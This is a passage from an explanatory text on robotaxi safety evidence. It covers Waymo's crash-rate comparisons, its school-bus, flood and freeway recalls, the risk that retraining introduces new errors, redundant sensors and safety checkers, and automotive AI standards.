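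The comparison also needs matching units. The rate of 1.09 counts deaths, whereas a fleet's record counts how many times its cars were involved in fatal crashes, and a single death often involves two or more vehicles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers human drivers in the areas where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024. Off the freeways, these drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

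Waymo's driverless cars had no reported fatal crashes in the same period, but they drove only about 50 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal involvements and have a 33% chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, they would average about six. One fatal involvement would be significantly fewer than six at the usual 5% level, but two would not. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report deaths as a separate category.

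### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough for a comparison. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges come from a simple calculation that allows for chance in Waymo's count but treats the human rate as exact.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
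| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The last row depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%.

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that every operator must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. Its researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers, starting in 2024 with an analysis of 7.1 million miles.

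Three adjustments make Waymo's crash rates and human drivers' more comparable. The first accounts for unreported crashes. Police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which may make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

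Waymo also weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive, because drivers crash more often per mile in dense districts. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then their cars collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as they are.

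### An independent analysis

Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. The driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% range 60% to 75%).

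The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

In San Francisco, Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends on which human benchmark is used. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate Waymo uses. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, and isn't weighted by where Waymo drives. With the IIHS rate, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90%. Waymo's benchmark matches its routes better, but the size of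 the reduction depends heavily on the adjustment for location.

The two analyses therefore agree more closely on the direction of the difference than on its size. They are not fully independent, because the IIHS researchers relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the operators.

Those descriptions can affect the results. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify which vehicle had struck the other, based on operators' accounts. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame their accounts. Human readers may be less affected by such framing, and the IIHS researchers required at least two of the three to agree on each case. However, they had no video to check.

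The IIHS study found one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to show a difference from human drivers. In the longer record, which runs to June 2026, Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected. These are large reductions, but the comparison does not separate children from adults, so it cannot show whether the gap between them found in research detectors also exists in Waymo's cars.

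### What a low average leaves open

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of the more severe crashes of automated cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. When Jang counted only occupied automated cars, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

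That percentage applies to how often a crash causes injury, not to how often cars crash. If filling every car raised Waymo's injury rate by the same percentage, from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, the reduction would still be about 72%. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

Changes in the software are harder to account for. The total mileage combines many versions, and a car today may behave differently from one in 2022. Suppose that one version doubled the rate of injury crashes but drove only 10 million of the 271 million miles. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and nobody would notice the bad version from that change.

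By the rule of three, a new version would need to drive at least 0.8 million miles without an injury crash, 14 million without a serious one, or about 136 million without a fatal one to show that it was better than the human benchmark. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so the company could quickly detect a large increase in injury crashes. But it would probably replace the version long before it had enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

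Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that researchers routinely combine data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they evaluate technology such as automatic emergency braking. These points support the claim that the fleet has reduced crashes so far. Waymo also says that it evaluates each new version before release, and confidence in the next version has to come mainly from those tests.

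The record is also limited to certain places. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Even among those five, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cities where Waymo has yet to operate.

Company authorship is a limited objection to these results. Waymo chose the benchmark, but the crash reports are compulsory, and anyone can download the data and try another method. Waymo also supplied the mileage, which outside researchers cannot check independently. If Waymo overstated it by 10%, the true injury rate would be 0.74 instead of 0.67, which would make little difference to a reduction of this size.

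Self-driving cars can also have a low overall crash rate and still repeatedly make a dangerous mistake in a particular situation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations by Waymo cars around school buses, but a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone isn't included in the crash count.

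The human average is also a low standard, because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo would also like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so it makes that comparison with a model of a single crash instead.

### The collision in Santa Monica

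On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the Waymo. The empty Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was travelling at 17 mph. The girl got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the road and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

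According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Waymo said that its car had slowed to less than 6 mph before it hit a child, whereas a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The second figure comes from a computer model of a driver who is sober and always watching the hazard. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced the model to estimate when such a driver would respond in an emergency. The modelled driver hits the child at a higher speed because a person takes longer than the car to start braking.

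This is a reasonable comparison of emergency reactions, but Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated cars, objects that it starts too late. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful driver would have expected children at school drop-off time and taken extra care before seeing one. He adds in Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records.

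A car approaching at 15 mph instead of 17 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had started braking at the same place and just as hard. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. The modelled driver, who brakes later, would have had to approach at about 10 mph to stop in time, or slightly faster because a slower car covers less ground while the driver reacts.

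These estimates use Waymo's own speeds and assume steady braking, so they are not a reconstruction, but they show that a modest reduction in speed could have mattered as much as the faster reaction. The car was well below the 25 mph limit where the collision happened, but the NTSB places the collision only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary account in March. Injury rates can't answer either question, because Waymo's cars could injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and this one could still have approached the school too fast.

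### How far the results apply to other companies

A good safety record for one driving system is little evidence that another is safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared companies operating in San Francisco and found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the human benchmark, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

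For most companies, outsiders cannot make this comparison. Operators must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo provides its driverless mileage. The institute identified ten crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that a person might have reported to the police. Zoox's crash rate would be more than twice the human rate if it drove one million miles in that time, but only about a quarter of the human rate if it drove ten million.

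Jang compares the types of crash that automated and human-driven cars have, which does not require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human-driven ones. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal. This suggests that driverless cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but the mix of crashes cannot show how often a fleet crashes.

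Most of this evidence also comes from Waymo. Waymo accounted for 455 of 456 crashes under the narrower of Jang's two definitions of driverless operation, and 79% under the broader one. Without Waymo, the rear-end figure was about 14 per 100, with a 95% range from 0 to 45.

Tesla's record needs particular care because most of its automated driving takes place in private cars with a person supervising. A low crash rate in those cars would reflect both the software and the drivers, who may have corrected many of its errors. Supervision can also introduce new errors. The IIHS notes that people monitoring such systems can lose attention or trust them too much. Tesla's driverless cars can't be compared in the way Waymo's can because their mileage is missing. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every operator to report its monthly mileage, separated by location and by whether a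 person was supervising.

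## Repairing and updating a learned driving system

A company that finds a dangerous mistake in its driving system can send new software to every car in its fleet. Waymo did this in less than two weeks for one repair in November 2025. Nobody can correct human drivers that quickly. But an update can also introduce a new mistake into every car, and this is harder to rule out when developers have retrained a learned component.

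### Why retraining can cause new errors

Suppose a programmer had written "at most four seconds" instead of "below four seconds" in the code for the radar unit of SMIRK, the experimental braking system. Engineers could fix this by changing one comparison and rerunning a handful of tests. The change could break something else, as edits to conventional software often do, but they can trace which other code uses the unit's output.

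A detector that misses wheelchair users has no single line of code to correct. Engineers instead add images of wheelchair users to the training set and retrain the network. Retraining can change any parameter, and the network uses the same parameters to detect everything else, so its other detections can change too.

An invented detector with a single adjustable parameter, w, shows the effect. It gives each object the score

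score = upright + w × wheels

where "upright" measures how much the object looks like an upright body, and "wheels" is 1 if it has wheels and 0 if it does not. The detector reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. Retraining on wheelchair users raises w from −0.2 to 0.3.

| Object | Upright | Wheels | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person walking | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9, found | 0.9, found |
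| Wheelchair user | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4, missed | 0.9, found |
| Parked bicycle | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1, ignored | 0.6, false alarm |

The system would have handled all three objects correctly with w set to 0, but training is unlikely to stop at that value unless the data include parked bicycles. When a network has millions of parameters, nobody can tell by inspecting them which other objects a change will affect.

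The total number of errors can hide this. Suppose retraining reduces a detector's errors on 10,000 test cases from 100 to 80.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 9,870 | 30 | 9,900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 9,920 | 80 | 10,000 |

The new version repaired 50 errors and introduced 30. It is probably better overall, because if the two versions were equally good and the cases independent, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. It could still be more dangerous, for example if the repaired errors involved adults on a distant pavement and the new ones involve children at the kerb.

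Engineers can inspect those 30 cases, but the test set is only a sample. The new version fails on 0.3% of the cases that the old one got right, and it will probably fail on a similar share of the untested cases that the old one would get right. Retraining with the 30 cases included may fix them but break others.

Some of these changes are not caused by the new data, because networks trained on identical data can give different outputs for the same input, as D'Amour and colleagues found with 50 image classifiers.

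*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes the wider problem as "changing anything changes everything". A trained model mixes all its inputs, so adding, removing or altering one can change how much weight the model gives to the rest. The paper applies the same principle to training settings and the choice of data.

They also warned about models that depend on other models. Suppose a detector draws its boxes slightly too large, and engineers have tuned the planner to leave the right amount of room around them. If the engineers then make the boxes accurate, the car will pass closer to pedestrians, so improving one component makes the whole system worse. Conventional programs can also depend on each other's faults, but with learned components the dependence may exist only in the parameters, where no engineer wrote it down.

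### Limiting the new errors

Developers can start by comparing two versions case by case instead of by total errors. A release rule might allow 30 new errors on distant objects but none on children within stopping distance. Such rules make explicit the trade-off between regressions and improvements that one engineer described to Saeeda and Abraham.

They can also change the training. Continuing to train only on new examples can make a network lose abilities it had, so engineers usually mix in old examples. A further method penalises the new network for departing from the old one where the old one was right:

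total loss = L(θ) + λD(θ)

Here L is the ordinary training loss and D is the average difference between the two networks' outputs on examples that the old one got right. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary retraining. If λ is very large, the new network hardly differs from the old one and may still make the errors that engineers set out to repair.

Averaging several networks removes some of the random changes but takes more computation. Engineers can also make the update smaller by freezing most of the parameters and training only a few, but those few may still affect how the system handles many kinds of object.

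All these methods rely on examples that somebody has collected. To look for errors that those examples miss, developers can run the new version in a working car without letting it steer, and record where it disagrees with the old one. They can then install it on a few cars before the rest.

A small trial can miss a rare error. If a new version mishandles one school bus in 1,000, a trial with 500 school bus encounters has a 39% chance of revealing the problem. By the rule of three, a 95% chance requires about 3,000 encounters. A trial during the school holidays would include almost no school buses.

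### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers must generally wait. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and along its other side, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents were highly likely to have happened already.

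The investigation led to a *safety recall*, which is a manufacturer's formal notice to a regulator that it will remedy a defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the defect. The cars already had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

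Sculley and colleagues had warned of this kind of failure, in which a change to one part of a system makes another part misbehave. Machine learning may not have caused it, since a new conventional formula for prediction could have had the same effect. Developers often use trained networks to predict other road users' movements, and the choice between moving and waiting could be a hand-written rule, but Waymo does not say how it built either part.

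The recall form has a space for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank here and in two later reports, about flooded roads and freeway construction zones. Public filings like these may not show whether a learned component, a hand-written rule or a human caused a failure.

A car that has stopped for a school bus must stay there until the lights go off and the arm folds back. Engineers can easily write this requirement, and they could check most of it using simulated road users, without camera images. Waymo's tests before the August release either did not include the situation that triggers the fault or did not reproduce the fault.

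Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. At the end of the month a company committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. After the update, moving out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

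The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. On 24 November, the director of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo told Axios it believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses.

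### A wrong answer from a remote helper

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a question to a *remote assistance* agent, a person who advises the company's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

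A fourth vehicle passed the bus before the agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The car had stopped correctly, but a human agent gave the wrong answer. A better bus detector might have made the question unnecessary, but designing the car not to pass an extended stop arm on one person's answer alone would also have prevented the violation. In its account, the NTSB does not say what the agent could see or why the agent answered "No", and investigators had not determined the probable cause.

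The January incident also differs from the defect that Waymo described in December. In that defect, a car moved on because it registered as blocking another vehicle, whereas in January a car moved on after receiving advice. A repair could therefore have fully fixed the December defect without preventing the January incident.

In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), NHTSA had already asked for much of the information needed to separate such causes. It asked what role remote assistance played, how Waymo had changed the system since March 2020, and how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, it also requested video, the car's planned path and its predictions of how other road users would move.

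### The query after the repair

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query is an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. NHTSA will examine the repair and the causes of the later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of incidents, because an incident may not lead to a citation, as happened with the first known case of the defect. Schools are also closed for part of the period since March.

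The regulator's finding is also limited, because the period after the repair was much longer than the period before it. Suppose the defect caused four incidents a week for the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November 2025, or 36 in total. If the repair then reduced the rate to one a week, the cars would have 40 more incidents over the next 40 school weeks. Most of the incidents would have happened after the repair, even though it cut the weekly rate by three-quarters.

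A rate per encounter with a stopped bus would settle this, but NHTSA treats even its total number of incidents as confidential. News reports cite 19 violations in Austin, but the district had already listed 19 in the letter that Topka mentioned in November 2025, so that figure cannot show how many came later. The query shows that cars kept passing school buses after the update, but not yet whether the original defect survived, the update introduced a new one, or remote agents gave more wrong answers.

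### Flooded roads

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 show how a company can limit where its cars drive while it works on a repair. On 20 April an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going.

The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. These limits were an interim remedy, and in May Waymo was still developing the final one. In its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy.

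The car detected the water, so the failure was not simply that a network didn't recognise something unusual. The system may have underestimated the depth, which could be an error in a learned component, or it may have followed a rule to slow down when it should have stopped. The report supports either explanation.

### Closed freeway lanes and California's ban

The freeway failures lasted longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and the company imposed restrictions again.

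This time Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. The company began installing it on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

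California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Soon afterwards, Waymo withdrew from freeways across the country and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still developing a final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim measure. Waymo also issued a second recall, for the same number of vehicles, because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. It had corrected that problem before it filed the recall notice.

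In the version of its recall report submitted to NHTSA on 2 July, Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone probably involves a learned component, since developers normally use trained networks to interpret camera images. Wrong priorities could come from a trained planner or a hand-written rule. The report does not give the number of events involving each cause.

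The October and November incidents show that the June update did not solve the whole problem, but they do not establish that retraining caused new errors. The cars may have encountered types of closure that they had never handled well. The incidents are also consistent with the low injury rate in Waymo's overall crash record, which leaves out freeways and does not count a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

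### Drift and field monitoring

A driving system can also get worse without an update. *Drift* is distribution shift that develops after release, as the world becomes less like the data engineers used. Road crews may adopt a new kind of barrier, for instance, or people may learn that robotaxis always give way and start stepping out in front of them. Sometimes the images stay the same but the right response changes, as when a city alters a traffic rule.

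Waymo's reports do not attribute any of these defects to drift. The school-bus defect came with a particular release. In the flood and construction-zone recalls, Waymo dated the affected systems back to March 2022, which suggests that those weaknesses existed for years before the cars met conditions that exposed them.

Developers use *field monitoring*, the collection and analysis of data from cars in service, to look for drift and for errors introduced by updates. This data isn't labelled with the right answers, so engineers watch for indirect signs of problems, such as hard braking, requests for remote assistance, disagreement between sensors and unusually low model confidence.

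Suppose 2% of a detector's reports normally have low confidence, but one week 3% of 10,000 reports do. If the reports are independent, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, so a rise of one point is far too large to be chance. But the cause might only be rainy weather. An engineer has to examine a sample of the recordings to find out whether the detector is making more mistakes.

The worst errors may produce no warning sign. If a car illegally passes a school bus without hesitating, its own data can look like ordinary driving unless engineers have written a check for that violation, so outside observers are valuable. Austin's school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. A district without cameras would probably have recorded far fewer violations by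 the same software.

Engineers can use recordings from the field as new training data, but they need to check these recordings too. If they used remote agents' answers as labels, the "No" from 12 January would train a network to treat a bus with its stop arms out as having no active signals.

Waymo detected the first known case of the school-bus defect through field monitoring on 22 September 2025 and finished installing the correction eight weeks later. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time, though a growing share of the cars had the correction during the last 12 days. Releasing the correction sooner would have reduced the number of buses passed illegally but left less time to test the new version for other errors.

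## System design and the safety case

Engineers cannot fully verify a learned pedestrian detector, so they design the rest of the car to limit the harm when the detector is wrong. They then write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Redundant sensors

A second sensor can catch what the first one misses. Suppose a camera channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000, a laser channel also misses one in 1,000, and the car brakes if either reports a person. The car then fails only when both channels miss the same person:

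P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(laser misses, given that the camera missed)

If the errors are independent, the second factor is still 1 in 1,000, and the result is one in a million. If some misses have a cause that defeats both channels at once, the result is much worse. Let p be each channel's miss rate and c the share of its misses that come from shared causes. Then

P(both miss) ≈ cp + ((1 − c)p)²

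| Share of misses with a shared cause | People missed by both channels, per million |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Shared causes of failure are hard to exclude. Heavy rain weakens both camera images and laser returns. Two networks that use different sensors may still have the same gaps if their training data came from the same drives. Running one network on two computers protects only against broken hardware, because both copies make the same mistakes.

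The channels can also fail together because some people are harder to detect. Suppose that all the misses occur in the hardest 1% of encounters, where each channel misses one person in ten. Even if the errors are independent within those encounters, both channels miss 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one person in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. Conventional software has this weakness too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students separately write programs from the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

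Engineers can measure the dependence by checking how often the laser also misses the people the camera missed. To be 95% confident that this happens less than 1% of the time, they need about 300 pedestrians whom the camera missed, all detected by the laser. If the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, that takes about 300,000 pedestrians, and it shows only that both sensors miss the same person less than once in 100,000. Demonstrating a rate below one in a million directly would take three million pedestrians without a joint miss.

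A car that brakes when either channel reports a person also brakes for every false alarm from either one. Requiring the channels to agree removes most false alarms but almost doubles the misses compared with a single channel, to 1,999 per million if the errors are independent. With three independent channels and a majority vote, the car would miss about three people per million and have fewer false alarms, but it would need a third kind of sensor that fails for different reasons.

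### A checker for the learned planner

*Safely Entering the Deep*, by Borg, Englund and colleagues, recommends a "safety cage", a component that monitors a learned one and intervenes when its output is unacceptable. Checking that a proposed path is safe enough is easier than finding a good path through traffic, so engineers can often write the checker for a learned planner as conventional software and test it against a specification. For this design, ISO 26262 allows developers to assign a requirement at the highest integrity level to an independent checker and build the planner under ordinary quality management.

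Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules for such checkers in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The minimum distance to the car ahead is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the car's own speed, u is the speed of the car ahead and ρ is the response time. During that time the car might accelerate at a rate a, and then brake at a rate b, while the car ahead brakes at up to B. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is about 40 metres. If the planner proposes a 30-metre gap, the checker slows the car down.

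People have to choose these values. If the car ahead can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the minimum gap rises to 45 metres. Pessimistic values make the car safer in theory, but other drivers will keep pulling into the large gaps it leaves.

The checker also needs its own detector, and preferably its own sensors, so that one missed object does not cause both the checker and the planner to fail. The checker catches only the mistakes its designers thought of. A rule about collisions, for example, would not have stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses.

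### Stopping and staying out

A car can end its journey early when a part breaks or when low confidence indicates that it may have misread the scene. Engineers call the state it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, which is usually a stop at the roadside. The United Nations' new rules on automated driving call this a "mitigated risk condition". According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a system that relies on a person to take over must check that the person is ready, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds.

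To stop safely after a failure, the car needs backup brakes, steering, power and computing. It also has to choose a suitable place and moment. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her. Stopping can also cause problems when many cars do it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. A backlog formed, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited.

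Developers can avoid some of these situations by restricting the operational design domain, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. This is often the quickest remedy because it does not depend on improving a network. But a car that must not drive in fog can still enter a fog bank during a journey, and must then drive safely until it can stop. Engineers therefore also need some evidence from outside the domain. Developers also cannot exclude every difficult situation, since a child may step into almost any city street.

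### When one network does the driving

These measures are easiest to apply when perception and planning are separate. An end-to-end network combines the two, so engineers may have no list of detected pedestrians from which to calculate a miss rate. If the car fails to slow down for a child, they cannot tell from the steering and braking alone whether the network failed to recognise her or recognised her and chose the wrong speed. Without a list of detected objects to compare with the car's path, a conventional checker also needs its own perception. Engineers can still test the whole car, but they need enough driving to expose failures of every kind.

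End-to-end training does have advantages, such as that the network can learn to retain whatever information helps it drive. In a system with separate parts, people decide what information perception passes to planning, and they may discard something important. Uber's software, for example, discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

Tesla announced in 2024 that a single network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets in its supervised driving software. In 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, responded to concerns about such networks by saying that they can also produce a three-dimensional map of the surroundings and descriptions in words. Wayve, a British developer, has built a research model called LINGO-2 that drives and produces a commentary on its driving.

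Such outputs help engineers find faults, but the network may not have based its decision on them. It could mark a cyclist correctly on the map and still steer as if the road were empty. A better test is to remove the cyclist from a simulated scene and check whether the path changes.

Other developers keep a separate check. In January 2026 Nvidia said that its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety system. Waymo said in December 2025 that it trains its networks together end to end but has them produce an explicit description of objects and roads, and that separate software checks the planned path. These designs again give engineers something to measure, but engineers still have to show that the check does not fail in the same situations as the network.

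### How the standards changed

In 2017, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki identified five areas where ISO 26262 conflicted with machine learning. The standard tied hazards to malfunctions, but a driver who trusts a working system too much can also be in danger. It did not cover failures particular to neural networks. It assumed complete specifications and a stable hierarchy of components, but an end-to-end network has no such hierarchy. Many of its software methods assumed that people write code line by line. The researchers recommended stating each method's purpose so that developers could find an equivalent for neural networks, and advised against encouraging end-to-end designs.

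Borg, Englund and colleagues reached a similar conclusion two years later after workshops with car-industry experts in Sweden. They found that the standard largely conflicted with the nature of deep neural networks and recommended borrowing methods from aerospace.

ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, extended the analysis to hazards that arise without any fault. Engineers look for a *functional insufficiency*, such as a detector's weakness with pale clothing, and a *triggering condition* that exposes it, such as snow. They classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They can reduce the known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its use, but they have to search for the unknown ones.

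Testers can use a simple statistical method to estimate how much such a search has missed. If they record 10,000 unusual events and 50 kinds of event appear exactly once, about 0.5% (50/10,000) of the next unusual events will be of a kind they have never recorded. The estimate does not measure how dangerous those events will be, and it applies only if the car continues to drive in similar places.

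In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in production road vehicles. It addresses wrong outputs, development errors and random hardware faults, and covers the work from safety requirements through data, design and testing to monitoring in use. Its contents list includes regular re-evaluation of the safety argument and renewed approval after retraining. The specification focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO already lists it for revision.

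### The stop-sign detector's safety argument

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the stop-sign detector, starting with the targets that engineers derived from a tolerable number of missed signs. The next step is to write requirements for the data and check the dataset against them. The images came from German roads, although the car is meant for Britain. The last column below lists questions that each check leaves open.

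| Data requirement | What the engineers did | Open question |
| --- | --- | --- |
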